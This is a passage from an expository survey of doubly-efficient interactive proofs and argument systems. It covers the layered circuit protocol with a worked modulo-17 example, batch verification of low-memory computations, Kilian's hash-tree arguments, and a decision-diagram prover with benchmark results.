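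The same difficulty arises with half-sums in sum-check, where polynomials solve it. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum apply this solution to each layer of the circuit.

### From one layer to the next

Each gate in layer $i$ gets a label of $k$ bits, where $2^k$ is at least the number of gates in the layer, and unused labels get the value 0. The layer's gate values then form a table with $2^k$ entries. Let $V_i$ be the multilinear extension of this table. If a prover changes even one gate value, $V_i$ changes at almost every point.

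A wiring polynomial describes how two neighbouring layers are connected. For labels $a$, $b$ and $c$, let $A_i(a,b,c)$ be 1 if gate $a$ in layer $i$ adds the values of gates $b$ and $c$ in layer $i+1$, and 0 otherwise. Let $M_i$ describe the multiplication gates in the same way, and extend both functions to multilinear polynomials. By the rules of arithmetization, these two kinds of gate are enough to express any Boolean circuit. For every point $z$,

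$$V_i(z) = \sum_{b,c\in\{0,1\}^k}\Big[A_i(z,b,c)\big(V_{i+1}(b)+V_{i+1}(c)\big)+M_i(z,b,c)\,V_{i+1}(b)\,V_{i+1}(c)\Big].$$

When $z$ is the label of a gate, only one term of the sum can be nonzero, and that term equals the gate's value. Both sides are multilinear in $z$ and agree on all labels, so they agree everywhere.

At the start of a phase, the prover has to defend a claim $V_i(z) = v$ at a single point. The phase replaces it with a claim about a single point of $V_{i+1}$:

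1. The two parties run sum-check on the formula above. It has $2k$ rounds, one for each bit of $b$ and $c$, and ends with random points $b$ and $c$ and a claimed value for the expression in the brackets.
2. The verifier computes the wiring polynomials at $(z,b,c)$. It cannot compute $V_{i+1}(b)$ and $V_{i+1}(c)$, because that would require the values of the whole layer, so it needs them from the prover.
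3. To supply both values at once, the prover sends a polynomial $q(t)$ of degree at most $k$, which it claims is $V_{i+1}$ along the straight line through $b$ and $c$. The line is $b + t(c-b)$, so $q(0)$ and $q(1)$ are the claimed values at $b$ and $c$.
4. The verifier substitutes $q(0)$ and $q(1)$ into the brackets and rejects if the result differs from the value that sum-check left. Otherwise it picks a random $t$, and the new claim is that $V_{i+1}$ equals $q(t)$ at the point $b + t(c-b)$.

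Without the line, the number of claims would double with every layer. MIT avoids this without a line by keeping two claims per layer and running a sum-check for each with the same random numbers. Both sum-checks end at the same points $b$ and $c$, so again only two claims remain, but the number of sum-check messages doubles.

After $D$ phases, the prover is left with a claim about the value of the input layer's multilinear extension at one point. The verifier knows the input, so it computes this value itself and accepts if the claim is correct.

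### A circuit with three gates

An example circuit takes the inputs 3, 2, 1 and 4. Two gates multiply them in pairs, which gives 6 and 4, and an output gate adds these to get 10. All arithmetic in the proof is modulo 17.

The middle layer has two gates, so one bit is enough for a label. Gate 0 has the value 6 and gate 1 has the value 4, and their multilinear extension is $V(r) = 6-2r$. The output gate adds gate 0 and gate 1, so its wiring polynomial is $(1-b)c$, which is 1 for $b=0$, $c=1$ and 0 for the other three pairs. The honest prover's claim is therefore

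$$10=\sum_{b,c\in\{0,1\}}(1-b)\,c\,\big(V(b)+V(c)\big)=\sum_{b,c\in\{0,1\}}(1-b)\,c\,(12-2b-2c).$$

In the first round of sum-check, the prover replaces $b$ with $X$ and sums over $c$. The term with $c=0$ vanishes, so the prover sends $(1-X)(10-2X)$. Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 0, which sum to 10 as required. The verifier draws $b=3$, and the claimed value becomes $(-2)\cdot 4=-8$, which is 9 modulo 17.

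Next the prover sends $-2Y(6-2Y)$, with $Y$ in place of $c$. Its values at 0 and 1 are 0 and $-8$, so this check succeeds too. The verifier draws $c=2$, and the new claimed value is $-4\cdot 2=-8$, which is the same as before by coincidence.

The wiring polynomial at $(3,2)$ is $(1-3)\cdot 2=-4$, so the remaining claim is that $-4\,(V(3)+V(2))=-8$. The line from 3 to 2 is $3-t$, and along it $V$ equals $6-2(3-t)=2t$. The prover sends $q(t)=2t$, thereby claiming that $V(3)=0$ and $V(2)=2$. These values pass the check because $-4\,(0+2)=-8$. The verifier draws $t=5$, which leaves only the claim that $V(-2)=10$.

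The next phase leads to the inputs. Label them with two bits, so that the values at 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 3, 2, 1 and 4. Their multilinear extension is

$$W(x,y)=3-2x-y+4xy.$$

Gate $p$ of the middle layer multiplies the inputs $(p,0)$ and $(p,1)$. With such a regular pattern, a sum over $p$ alone is enough, and each gate carries the weight $(1-r)(1-p)+rp$ that it has in $V(r)$. At $r=-2$ this weight is $3-5p$. Since $W(p,0)=3-2p$ and $W(p,1)=2+2p$, the claim is

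$$10=\sum_{p\in\{0,1\}}(3-5p)(3-2p)(2+2p).$$

The prover sends $s(X)=(3-5X)(3-2X)(2+2X)$. Its values at 0 and 1 are 18 and $-8$, which sum to 10. The verifier draws $p=2$, where $s(2)=(-7)(-1)\cdot 6=42$, or 8 modulo 17. It then computes $W(2,0)=-1$ and $W(2,1)=6$ from the inputs. The product of these two values and the weight $-7$ is also 8 modulo 17, so the verifier accepts. It does not need to merge the two points because it knows the inputs, but in a large circuit merging them saves it one evaluation.

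A prover that had computed $1\cdot 4=5$ would claim an output of 11. Its middle layer would be 6 and 5, with the multilinear extension $6-r$. Suppose it uses these values consistently as long as it can, and the verifier draws the same numbers as before:

| Variable | Correct polynomial | Polynomial sent | Check | Random value | Correct value | Claimed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | $(1-X)(10-2X)$ | $(1-X)(11-X)$ | $11+0=11$ | 3 | 9 | 1 |
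| $c$ | $-2Y(6-2Y)$ | $-2Y(9-Y)$ | $0+1=1$ | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| $t$ | $2t$ | $3+t$ | $-4\,(3+4)=6$ | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| $p$ | $s(X)$ | $s(X)-2X$ | $1+7=8$ | 2 | 8 | 4 |

In the last row, the prover must invent a polynomial because the true inputs do not give $V(-2)=8$. The verifier computes 8, not 4, from the inputs and rejects.

The four messages have degrees of at most 2, 2, 1 and 3, so a cheating prover escapes with probability at most $8/17$. In a larger field the bound becomes tiny. If every layer has $2^k$ gates, a phase consists of $2k$ sum-check rounds of degree 2 and one line polynomial of degree $k$. The probability that a false claim becomes true somewhere in $D$ phases is at most

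$$\frac{D\,(2\cdot 2k+k)}{|F|}=\frac{5kD}{|F|}.$$

With 20 layers of about a million gates each and $p=2^{61}-1$, this is less than one in $10^{15}$. The prover sends 141 field elements per layer, about 23 kilobytes in all, for a computation with 21 million gates.

### The honest prover's savings

The honest prover first runs the circuit and records every gate value. Its sums then range over pairs of gates, whereas the older protocols sum over every possible memory state. A layer of a million gates has about $2^{40}$ pairs, but the wiring polynomials are zero for all but about a million of them. The prover can therefore go through the list of gates once in each round, which takes about $2^k\cdot k$ operations for a layer of $2^k$ gates. Later implementations need fewer.

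Goldwasser and colleagues attribute the saving to the order in which the proof proceeds. Earlier protocols turned the whole computation into one algebraic expression, while theirs proves a statement about one parallel step at a time, without putting the intermediate results into a single large formula.

### What uniformity is for

In step 2 of each phase, the verifier must evaluate the wiring polynomials at a random point. In general, that requires going through every gate, which takes as long as running the circuit. In the three-gate example, the verifier used the short expression $(1-b)c$ instead. Regular wiring patterns in large circuits also have short expressions. For example, if gate $p$ always reads gates $(p,0)$ and $(p,1)$, the wiring polynomial is a product of about $k$ simple factors, one for each bit of the label.

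An arbitrary log-space uniform circuit may not have such a visible pattern, but a small program can still print it. Goldwasser and colleagues use this in two stages. They start with computations that need only logarithmic memory, so the machine has polynomially many memory states. As in Barrington and Maciel's protocol, summing over midpoints doubles the number of steps that a table of transitions covers, so about $\log n$ doublings cover the whole run. The resulting circuit is shallow, and its wiring is regular enough for the verifier to evaluate the wiring polynomials itself.

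For any other uniform circuit, the verifier asks the prover for the values of the wiring polynomials. The prover could lie, so it must also prove that the values are correct. It can do this with the protocol from the previous stage because printing the circuit takes only logarithmic memory.

Goldreich replaces the second stage with a universal circuit, which first constructs the desired circuit and then evaluates it. The universal circuit is regular throughout, so the verifier can handle its wiring without help. But his simplified proof has about $(\log n)^2\cdot D$ rounds, compared with $\log n\cdot D$ for the original theorem. Neither approach covers every circuit that a polynomial-time algorithm can output, and Jin notes that no general method is known for those.

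For a circuit without a short description, the verifier can process the wiring before it knows the input. It needs the wiring polynomials only at points determined by its own random numbers, so it can choose those numbers early, evaluate the polynomials in time polynomial in $S$, and store only the results. The protocol then runs as fast as it would for a uniform circuit. But the stored results can be used for only one proof, because a prover that has seen the random numbers could use them to cheat in the next.

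### Why depth determines the verifier's cost

Each phase moves the claim down by one layer and takes the verifier about $\mathrm{polylog}(S)$ steps, so its total work grows in proportion to $D$. Giving a layer a thousand times as many gates would add little to that work, because the gate labels would be only 10 bits longer.

Two circuits for adding $2^{20}$ numbers can have the same number of gates but very different depths. A circuit that adds each number in turn to a running total has over a million layers, while one that adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, has 20. The verifier needs one phase per layer, so checking the first circuit would take it longer than adding the numbers itself.

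Skipping layers does not help in general. Each gate has two inputs, so it depends on $2^j$ gates $j$ layers down. A formula connecting layers that are $j$ apart has to sum over the labels of all $2^j$ gates together, and sum-check would need a round for every bit of every label.

For a program that consists of $T$ steps in strict sequence, the depth is at least about $T$, so the verifier saves no time. It does save memory, because it only has to store the current claim. The theorem therefore gives every polynomial-time computation a public-coin proof with an efficient honest prover and a verifier that uses polynomial time and logarithmic memory. It was previously unknown whether such verifiers could handle all polynomial-time problems, even with honest provers of unlimited computing power.

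### Quantified formulas as circuits

The theorem doesn't require $S$ to be polynomial in $n$, so it also applies to a circuit that evaluates a quantified formula exhaustively. For a formula with $m$ variables, the bottom part of the circuit evaluates the unquantified formula $\varphi$ under each of the $2^m$ assignments. The $m$ layers above it, one for each quantifier, combine the values in pairs using the arithmetic rules for $\forall$ and $\exists$, so each layer halves the number of values.

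This circuit has a depth of about $m$, plus the much smaller depth of $\varphi$, and a size $S$ of about $2^m$ times the length of $\varphi$. Since $\log S$ is roughly $m$, the verifier's time is polynomial in $m$ and nearly linear in the length of the formula. But the honest prover must still evaluate the whole game tree, and its time is polynomial in $S$ and therefore exponential in $m$.

The resulting protocol is essentially Shen's. Let $V_i$ be the multilinear extension of the $2^i$ values that remain when $i$ variables are still free. If the next quantifier is $\forall$, then

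$$V_i(r)=\sum_{p\in\{0,1\}^i} w(r,p)\,V_{i+1}(p,0)\,V_{i+1}(p,1),$$

where $w(r,p)$ is the weight of entry $p$ at the point $r$. Sum-check takes $i$ rounds and replaces $p$ with a random point $r'$. It does the work of Shen's $i$ linearizations. The two points left over, $(r',0)$ and $(r',1)$, differ only in their last coordinate, so the line polynomial is $q(t)=V_{i+1}(r',t)$. This is exactly the message that the prover sends in Shen's protocol when it removes a quantifier.

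Both protocols need $m(m+1)/2$ rounds to get from the output to the truth table of $\varphi$. For a game of 40 single-bit moves, that is 820 rounds, in which the prover sends about 26 kilobytes, but the tree still has $1.1$ trillion leaves. An honest prover that goes through a full tree layer by layer has no advantage over Shen's.

### Alternating claims with an efficient honest prover

The honest prover runs in polynomial time if some uniform circuit of polynomial size decides the claim, and the verifier is fast if that circuit is also shallow. In the simplest case, the number of quantified bits $m$ is at most $c\log_2 n$ for a constant $c$, so the game tree has at most $n^c$ leaves.

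Since naming one of $n$ objects takes $\log_2 n$ bits, this covers any fixed number of quantifiers over objects in the input. The absence of cliques is a claim of this kind with only "for all" quantifiers. Goldreich proves it with sum-check alone. Let $\chi(u,v)$ be 1 if points $u$ and $v$ have a link and 0 otherwise, with $\chi(v,v)=0$. A network has no clique of $t$ points exactly when

$$\sum_{v_1,\dots,v_t}\;\prod_{j<k}\chi(v_j,v_k)=0.$$

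With the multilinear extension in place of $\chi$, the verifier runs in time nearly linear in the size of the network, while the prover takes time $n^t$ up to logarithmic factors. This is a real saving for the verifier if, as researchers conjecture, finding cliques takes time $n^{ct}$ for some constant $c > 0$.

The claim that no two monitoring stations can cover a computer network has alternating quantifiers, since it means that for every choice of two machines, some other machine is linked to neither. Goldreich describes a simple doubly-efficient proof for claims of this form, where the final condition depends on only a few bits of the input. His construction extends to any fixed number of alternations.

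With 1,000 machines, the claim about two stations involves a billion combinations, which a computer can handle, but nine stations would involve $10^{30}$. The honest prover's time is polynomial for any fixed number of stations, but the exponent grows with that number. The prover's work is therefore feasible only for a few choices among many objects, or somewhat more choices among few objects.

Circuits can also handle some games with more lines of play than any prover could list, because different lines often lead to the same position. Suppose a board allows about a million positions and the players make 100 moves in total, with two options at each move. A prover that works from the list of moves, as Shen's does, would have to consider all $2^{100}$ lines of play. A circuit needs only one gate for each position and move number, or about 100 million gates in 100 layers. At the opponent's turn,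 a gate multiplies the values of the two positions that can follow, and at E's turn it combines them by the rule for "or".

If the rules for moving are simple enough to give a short wiring polynomial, the verifier in this game reads about 113 kilobytes, and the honest prover performs a few billion operations, up to a constant factor. This saving requires each position to include everything that affects the rest of the game. In Geography, a position must include the set of cities already named, so the number of positions is itself exponential.

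The number of moves also has to stay small. If the game on the board with a million positions lasted a million moves, the circuit would have a million layers, and the prover would have to send more than a gigabyte of messages.

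## Feasible provers for deep computations, and what they cannot reach

The game of a million moves on a board with a million positions is too long for the Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum protocol, as is any long program in which each step depends on the one before, because the circuit is so deep that the verifier has too much work to do. Summing over midpoints makes the circuit shallow, but if the program has $S$ bits of memory, the circuit must then cover all $2^S$ memory states, which is too much work for the prover.

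*Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2020; first published in 2016) overcomes this limitation for polynomial-time programs that use little memory. The honest prover runs in polynomial time, and the proof is sound against cheating provers with unlimited computing power.

### Cutting the run into segments

Suppose a program runs for a million steps with 1,000 bits of memory. The prover sends the memory state after every 10,000 steps, about 12 kilobytes in all. This replaces the original claim with 100 smaller ones, each of which states that 10,000 steps lead from one state to the next.

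If the verifier checks these 100 claims one by one, it needs 100 proofs and gains nothing. Checking a few at random takes less work but is unsafe. A cheating prover can run the program honestly for 40 segments, switch to a state that leads to the result it wants, and continue honestly from there. Only one of the 100 claims is then false, and a verifier that checks five at random misses it 95% of the time.

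The verifier therefore needs batch verification, a way to prove all $k$ claims with far less than $k$ times the work of proving one. Shamir's protocol allows this, because a machine can check $k$ claims one after another in the same memory. Goldreich puts the verifier's time at about $(S+\log k)^4$ for $k$ claims, compared with $S^4$ for one. But the honest prover in that protocol takes exponential time.

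A batch proof with an efficient prover can be used to prove long runs in stages. The verifier can check very short runs by itself. Batching $k$ of them proves a run $k$ times as long, and batching $k$ of those proofs extends the run by another factor of $k$. With $k = n^{1/4}$, a run of $n^3$ steps takes 12 stages, however large $n$ is.

### Proving many claims together

Claims with exactly one valid witness are the easiest to batch. The claims about short segments each have only one, because a deterministic program has only one possible record of its steps.

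The prover first rewrites each witness as a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), a longer, redundant text in which a checker who reads a few random entries will probably find a fault if the claim is false. The $k$ PCPs form a table with one row for each claim. The verifier could read a few random columns, which contain the same few entries of every PCP. But a PCP is sound only if the prover has fixed it before learning which entries the checker will read, because otherwise the prover can invent entries that pass.

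The prover must therefore commit itself to the table without sending all of it. In Goldreich's account, the protocol has three steps:

1. For every column, the prover sends a checksum that is much shorter than the column.
2. The verifier asks for a few random columns. It checks that they match their checksums and that every row passes the PCP test.
3. The verifier asks for some random rows in full. It checks that each is the correct PCP for its claim and agrees with the columns from step 2.

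The checksum depends on a parameter $d$. Any two distinct columns that each differ from a given column in at most $d$ entries must have different checksums. For $d = 1$, two sums modulo a large prime are enough: the sum of the entries, and the sum of each entry times its row number. Two distinct columns that each differ from a third in at most one entry differ from each other in at most two rows, $i$ and $j$. If their plain sums agree, the differences in these rows are $e$ and $-e$, so the weighted sums differ by $e(i-j)$, which is not 0. For larger $d$, the prover sends $2d$ such sums, with higher powers of the row number as weights.

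The protocol's soundness follows from comparing the prover's answers with the correct table, which has a row of zeros for each false claim. At most one column within $d$ entries of the correct one matches the checksum. If the prover always sends that column, it has in effect fixed its answers before receiving the question, and the PCP test will probably expose a false claim. If it sends a column that differs from the correct one in more than $d$ rows, each of those rows contradicts the only PCP that would pass step 3, and the verifier will probably pick one of them.

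With 10,000 claims and $d = 100$, a checksum has 200 numbers, while a column has 10,000 entries. If more than 100 rows are bad, a random sample of 500 rows includes none of them with probability below 1%. The verifier can avoid reading the sampled rows in full by running the protocol again on them.

The argument depends on each claim having a single witness. If a claim had several, a prover could switch to a different valid PCP in many rows and still pass step 3.

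After the first stage, the claims to be batched have interactive proofs instead of witnesses, so Reingold and colleagues need a corresponding notion of uniqueness. They call an interactive proof unambiguous if, at each of the prover's turns, at most one message leaves the prover a substantial chance of convincing the verifier. Sum-check has this property. A prover that sends any polynomial other than the correct one almost certainly has to defend a false claim from then on, even if its opening claim was true. The verifier can therefore hold $k$ conversations in parallel, using the same random messages in each, while the prover sends checksums of its $k$ replies.

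When the verifier tests the chosen rows again, the prover already knows the random messages and could tailor its replies to them. To check the reply in round $i$, the verifier therefore repeats its messages up to that round and draws new random ones for the remaining rounds. If the reply was wrong, the prover will almost certainly fail in the new continuation. A conversation with $\ell$ rounds needs $\ell$ continuations, one for each reply.

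### Rounds, running times and memory

The theorem holds for every problem that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time with $S$ bits of memory. For any constant $\delta$ between 0 and $1/2$, it gives an interactive proof with these costs:

| Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|
| Rounds | $(1/\delta)^{O(1/\delta)}$, whatever the input length |
| Total message length | $n^\delta\cdot\mathrm{poly}(S)$ |
| Honest prover's time | polynomial in $n$ |
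| Verifier's time | $n\cdot\mathrm{polylog}(n) + n^\delta\cdot\mathrm{poly}(S)$ |

The verifier always accepts true claims and accepts false ones with probability at most $1/2$.

The number of rounds is constant but can be very large. For $\delta = 1/10$, the bound is $10^{10}$ even if the hidden constant is 1. The factor $n^\delta$ probably can't disappear while the number of rounds stays constant, because Babai's compression would then give every such computation a two-message proof with very little communication. Reingold and colleagues consider such a general speedup unlikely.

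Goldreich reports, from correspondence in 2017, that the polynomial in the memory $S$ is nearly quadratic. The verifier therefore runs in nearly linear time only if $S$ is below about $\sqrt n$, which is 1,000 bits for a million-bit input. He posed as an open problem whether $S^2$ can be reduced to $S$, which would allow about as much memory as the length of the input.

The theorem allows alternating claims to have a longer final check. An example is the claim that, whichever two machines an attacker infects, the defender can disconnect a third so that a simulated infection dies out. An algorithm can try all $n^3$ combinations in turn, reusing the same memory, so it needs only a few more counters than a single simulation. If the simulation takes polynomial time and little memory, the proof is doubly efficient, even when each step of the simulation depends on the last.

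The game of a million moves remains out of reach. Working backwards from the end requires a table of outcomes for all million positions, so $S$ is $10^6$ and $S^2$ is $10^{12}$, about the number of gates in the whole circuit.

*Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) makes batching more efficient, which extends the method to longer runs. In the older protocol, the verifier reads entire columns, and the factor of $\ell$ from the continuations builds up in the messages from stage to stage. In the new one, the prover uses the Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum protocol to show that the columns would pass, which is efficient because a shallow circuit can check them. The new protocol also treats the $\ell$ continuations as separate conversations, so the next round of sampling reduces their number again.

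How far this reaches follows from the growth of the messages. Let $L$ be a suitable power of $\log n$. Each stage multiplies the number of rounds by about $L$, and the message length per round by about $L$ times the current number of rounds. After $r$ stages there are about $L^r$ rounds, and the messages have grown by a factor of about $L\cdot L^2\cdots L^r$, or roughly $L^{r^2/2}$. This is polynomial in $n$ as long as $r$ is at most about $\sqrt{\log n/\log\log n}$. Each stage can lengthen the run by a polynomial factor, so the protocol covers programs with polynomial memory and up to

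$$T = n^{O\left(\sqrt{\log n/\log\log n}\right)}$$

steps. The earlier method reached only $n^{(\log n)^{\delta}}$ for some $\delta$ well below $1/2$. The new bound is slightly more than polynomial, so "doubly efficient" has a looser meaning here: the honest prover takes $T\cdot\mathrm{poly}(n)$ steps, and the verifier's time is polynomial but not nearly linear. For an input of a million bits, the square root is only about 2, so the improvement matters mainly for theory.

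Berger and colleagues also cite evidence that the uniqueness requirement can't be dropped entirely. If all NP claims had comparably short batch proofs with efficient provers, every NP problem would have a proof that hides which witness the prover used, even from a verifier with unlimited computing power. They think some NP problems probably have no such proof.

### Counting small cliques

Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum's theorem has a 70-page proof, but some problems need only sum-check. In Goldreich and Rothblum's protocol, the prover shows that a network has no clique of $t$ points by proving that a certain sum is 0. The same protocol can prove how many such cliques there are. The prover then claims a nonzero value for the sum, which counts each clique $t!$ times, once for each order of its points.

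With 1,024 machines and $t = 3$, the sum has about a billion terms. Identifying each machine takes ten bits, so sum-check takes 30 rounds. Each point occurs in two of the three factors, so the polynomials have degree 2, and the prover sends three coefficients in each round, or 90 in total.

The parties can use fewer rounds if they send longer messages. If each machine is labeled by two digits, each with 32 possible values, sum-check takes 6 rounds, but the polynomials have degree 62 and the prover sends 378 coefficients. Using digits with $h$ possible values divides the number of rounds by $\log_2 h$ and multiplies the computation by about $h$. Goldreich also describes a later protocol by the same two researchers that stays closer to the combinatorial structure of the problem.

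### Why nearly linear memory is a ceiling

No improvement of these protocols can give every polynomial-time problem a doubly-efficient proof unless all such problems can be solved in nearly linear memory, which would be surprising. As Goldreich points out, a recursive algorithm can decide any problem that has a doubly-efficient proof by going through all possible conversations between the prover and the verifier. This takes memory roughly proportional to the verifier's running time, which is nearly linear in such a proof.

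If all polynomial-time problems had such proofs, they could all be solved in nearly linear memory, even those whose known algorithms use $n^5$ bits. Nobody has ruled this out. But machines with $n^2$ bits of memory can solve some problems that machines with nearly linear memory provably cannot, so PSPACE would contain problems with no polynomial-time algorithm. Proving that every polynomial-time problem has a doubly-efficient proof would therefore separate polynomial time from PSPACE, which is still an open problem.

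Even if $S^2$ could be reduced to $S$, a gap would remain between this limit and what the protocols achieve. The protocol of Reingold and colleagues needs a single algorithm that is fast and uses little memory. The limit implies only that a problem with a doubly-efficient proof has a fast algorithm and a low-memory algorithm, possibly a different one. For example, a search for a route through a network is fast if it marks the points it has visited, but it then needs a bit for each point. A recursive search over midpoints needs only about $(\log n)^2$ bits but takes about $n^{\log n}$ steps. Goldreich left open whether either condition characterizes the problems with doubly-efficient proofs.

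### Committing to a long proof by hashing

The memory limit applies because soundness holds against every prover. The recursive algorithm finds the best possible prover strategy. In an argument system, that strategy may succeed on false claims too, so the algorithm no longer distinguishes true claims from false ones. An argument system can therefore cover computations that need far more memory.

Joe Kilian built the standard example in 1992. Like the batch protocol, it makes the prover fix a PCP before the verifier queries it, but it uses a hash function instead of checksums. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, say 256 bits. It is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two different texts with the same hash.

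The prover arranges the entries of the PCP in a row and hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, is left. To open an entry later, it sends the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level. The verifier recomputes the hashes up to the top and compares the result with the root. The protocol takes four messages:

1. The verifier picks a hash function at random from a family and sends its description.
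2. The prover writes out the PCP, computes the hash tree and sends the root.
3. The verifier sends the random numbers that determine which entries it will read.
4. The prover opens these entries. The verifier checks them against the root and applies the PCP test.

In the game of a million moves, the circuit has $10^{12}$ gates. Suppose its PCP has $2^{50}$ entries, about $10^{15}$. Each opened entry comes with 50 hashes of 32 bytes, or 1.6 kilobytes. If a single test reads 10 entries and misses a false claim at most half the time, then 40 tests take about 640 kilobytes, compared with more than a gigabyte for the circuit protocol. After writing the PCP, the honest prover needs about two weeks to hash it at a billion entries per second.

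A prover that can open the same entry to two different values has found a collision. The two paths start from different values but end at the same root, so somewhere along them two different pairs must have the same hash. A prover that can't find collisions is therefore bound to a single PCP once it has sent the root. The formal proof runs a successful cheating prover repeatedly from that point, with new questions each time, and assembles its answers into one PCP. If the claim is false, that PCP would have to pass the tests more often than any PCP for a false claim can.

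Collisions always exist, because there are more texts than 256-bit strings. A prover with unlimited computing power could find them and choose its entries after seeing the questions. Kilian's protocol is therefore safe only if collisions are hard to find and the cheating prover lacks the computing power to find them anyway.

Nobody has proved that collisions are hard to find for any family of hash functions, and Goldreich shows why every argument system of this kind depends on an unproven assumption. The best cheating strategy needs only polynomial memory. If polynomial-size circuits could compute everything that polynomial memory can, bounded provers could use that strategy, and any system sound against them would be sound against all provers. Proving that some argument system is sound only against bounded provers would therefore show that polynomial-size circuits cannot solve every problem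 in PSPACE, which nobody has proved.

The assumption lets Kilian's protocol cover every polynomial-time computation, however much memory it uses. The verifier's running time is linear in the input length, apart from a factor that depends on the desired level of security, and the communication grows only logarithmically with the computation's length.

The protocol also covers NP claims if the honest prover has a witness, even when nobody could find that witness in polynomial time. The prover can send much less than the whole witness, but Reingold and colleagues cite results by Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson that make such savings unlikely for interactive proofs in general. If messages much shorter than the witness were always enough to prove an NP claim, unsatisfiability would have surprisingly efficient interactive proofs.

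For polynomial-time computations, Kalai, Raz and Rothblum reduced the exchange to one message from the verifier and one reply from the prover. The verifier encrypts its questions, so the prover can compute answers without learning which entries the verifier requests. They had to assume that the encryption withstands attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time, but Brakerski and colleagues later showed that the usual assumption of security against polynomial-time attackers is enough. The known two-message arguments for all of NP rest on stronger assumptions.

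Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, apply Kilian's construction to computations that consult an oracle, and they note that related argument systems are already widely used in practice.

### Strategies too large to write down

For an alternating claim, the witness is a winning strategy. A prover who knows one for the game of 40 single-bit moves can commit to a PCP proving that the strategy wins along all million lines of play. Unlike Shen's prover, this prover does not have to evaluate the whole game tree. The hash function must then withstand attackers with at least as much computing power as the honest prover uses.

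This only postpones the problem, because with 200 moves the strategy has $2^{100}$ lines, and no prover can write down a PCP for all of them. Even if the strategy has a short description, the claim that it always wins is about every line, and nobody knows a short witness for such claims in general.

A better argument system is unlikely to remove this obstacle. If short hints made the honest prover efficient for every true quantified formula, the hints would serve as short certificates, as they would in an interactive proof. Soundness against bounded provers is enough, because the honest program with a false hint is a bounded cheating prover. Goldreich's definition of an argument system covers such provers even when they have extra information.

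## Measured prover costs in solvers, cryptographic systems and trained models

The obstacles to a fast prover concern the hardest formulas. Programs called solvers decide many quantified formulas that are too large for exhaustive search, because formulas about hardware or games often have regularities that a solver can exploit. The prover in Shen's protocol does not benefit from these regularities because it starts by writing out the truth table. A practical prover should do about as much work as a good solver does on the same formula.

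*A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) defines a protocol as competitive with an algorithm if, on every input, the honest prover is slower than the algorithm by at most a polynomial factor. (Bellare and Goldwasser used the same word for a prover with a decision oracle.) The prover in a competitive protocol may still take exponential time on hard formulas, so the existence of such a protocol would not imply that PSPACE is contained in BPP.

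### Decision diagrams as polynomials

The prover in *Making IP=PSPACE Practical* is competitive with a solver that uses binary decision diagrams. A binary decision diagram represents a Boolean function as a graph. Each node tests one variable and has one link for 0 and one for 1, each leading to a node for a later variable or to the final answer. Identical parts of the graph appear only once. A truth table for whether an even number of 100 variables are 1 has $2^{100}$ rows, but the diagram needs only 199 nodes that test variables, because it only has to keep track of whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd.

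A node that tests $x$ and links to functions $f_0$ and $f_1$ represents the polynomial $(1-x)f_0 + xf_1$. This is linear in $x$, so the whole diagram represents the function's multilinear extension, and the prover can evaluate it at any point with one short calculation per node. In the diagram for $x = y$, the two nodes that test $y$ have the values $1-4 = -3$ and $4$ at the point $(3,4)$. The root has the value $(1-3)(-3)+3\cdot 4 = 18$, or 1 modulo 17, as before. For the condition on 100 variables, 199 such calculations replace a sum with about $10^{30}$ terms.

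The protocol also asks about polynomials that are only partly linearized. Suppose the solver has diagrams for $f$ and $g$ and needs one for $f \wedge g$. The product $fg$ can have degree 2 in each variable, and linearizing it in $x$ gives

$$L_x(fg) = (1-x)\,f(0)\,g(0) + x\,f(1)\,g(1).$$

The solver's ordinary algorithm does the same thing. It splits both diagrams on $x$, then combines the two parts for $x=0$ and the two parts for $x=1$. If it processes each variable throughout the diagram before starting the next, its unfinished diagrams represent exactly the polynomials that the protocol needs. The prover records the changes so that it can return to any earlier stage. The same algorithm handles quantifiers, since each is an "and" or an "or" of the diagrams for $x=0$ and $x=1$.

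The same protocol can count satisfying assignments without a separate sum-check. The multilinear extension's value at the point where every coordinate is $1/2$ is the count divided by $2^n$, because each of the $2^n$ assignments has weight $2^{-n}$ there. Modulo 17, $1/2$ is 9, because $2\cdot 9 = 18$. For $(x_1 \vee x_2)\wedge\neg x_3$, the value at $(9,9,9)$ is $(9+9-81)(1-9)$, which is 11 modulo 17. Multiplying by $2^3 = 8$ gives 88, which is 3 modulo 17, the correct count.

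If the solver takes $T$ steps on a formula of length $\ell$ with $n$ variables, the prover takes time proportional to $T$ and the verifier takes time proportional to $n^2\ell$. The implementation, called blic, solved 96 of 172 false quantified formulas from a 2022 solver competition, with a limit of ten minutes each. Among three established solvers, CAQE solved 98 without producing certificates, PGBDDQ solved 91 and DepQBF solved 87. A regression estimated the overhead of certification at 2.8 times the time taken to compute the answer. The probability of accepting a false answer never exceeded $10^{-8.9}$, about one in 800 million, though the paper's abstract gives a lower figure of $10^{-10}$.

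These formulas suit the method. The experiment left out another track of the competition, whose formulas have so many variables that solvers based on decision diagrams do poorly without further optimization. For some functions, such as the middle bit of the product of two $n$-bit numbers, every variable order gives an exponentially large diagram.

A second test used formulas about a game in which players place dominoes on a line. PGBDDQ also uses decision diagrams, but it writes out a complete proof for a checker to read. For true formulas of three sizes, the results were:

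| Size | Solving and proving, blic | Solving and proving, PGBDDQ | Data sent, blic | Data sent, PGBDDQ | Checking, blic | Checking, PGBDDQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 s | 3.67 s | 1.2 MiB | 8.5 MiB | 0.01 s | 3.8 s |
| 20 | 0.54 s | 83 s | 12 MiB | 199 MiB | 0.07 s | 80 s |
| 40 | 25 s | 4,864 s | 132 MiB | 7,465 MiB | 0.95 s | 5,141 s |

PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python, and the proofs are text files, which accounts for part of the difference. But the gap in checking time also grows with size, from a factor of 380 to about 5,400, which a slower programming language alone would not explain.

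### Checking a system's specification

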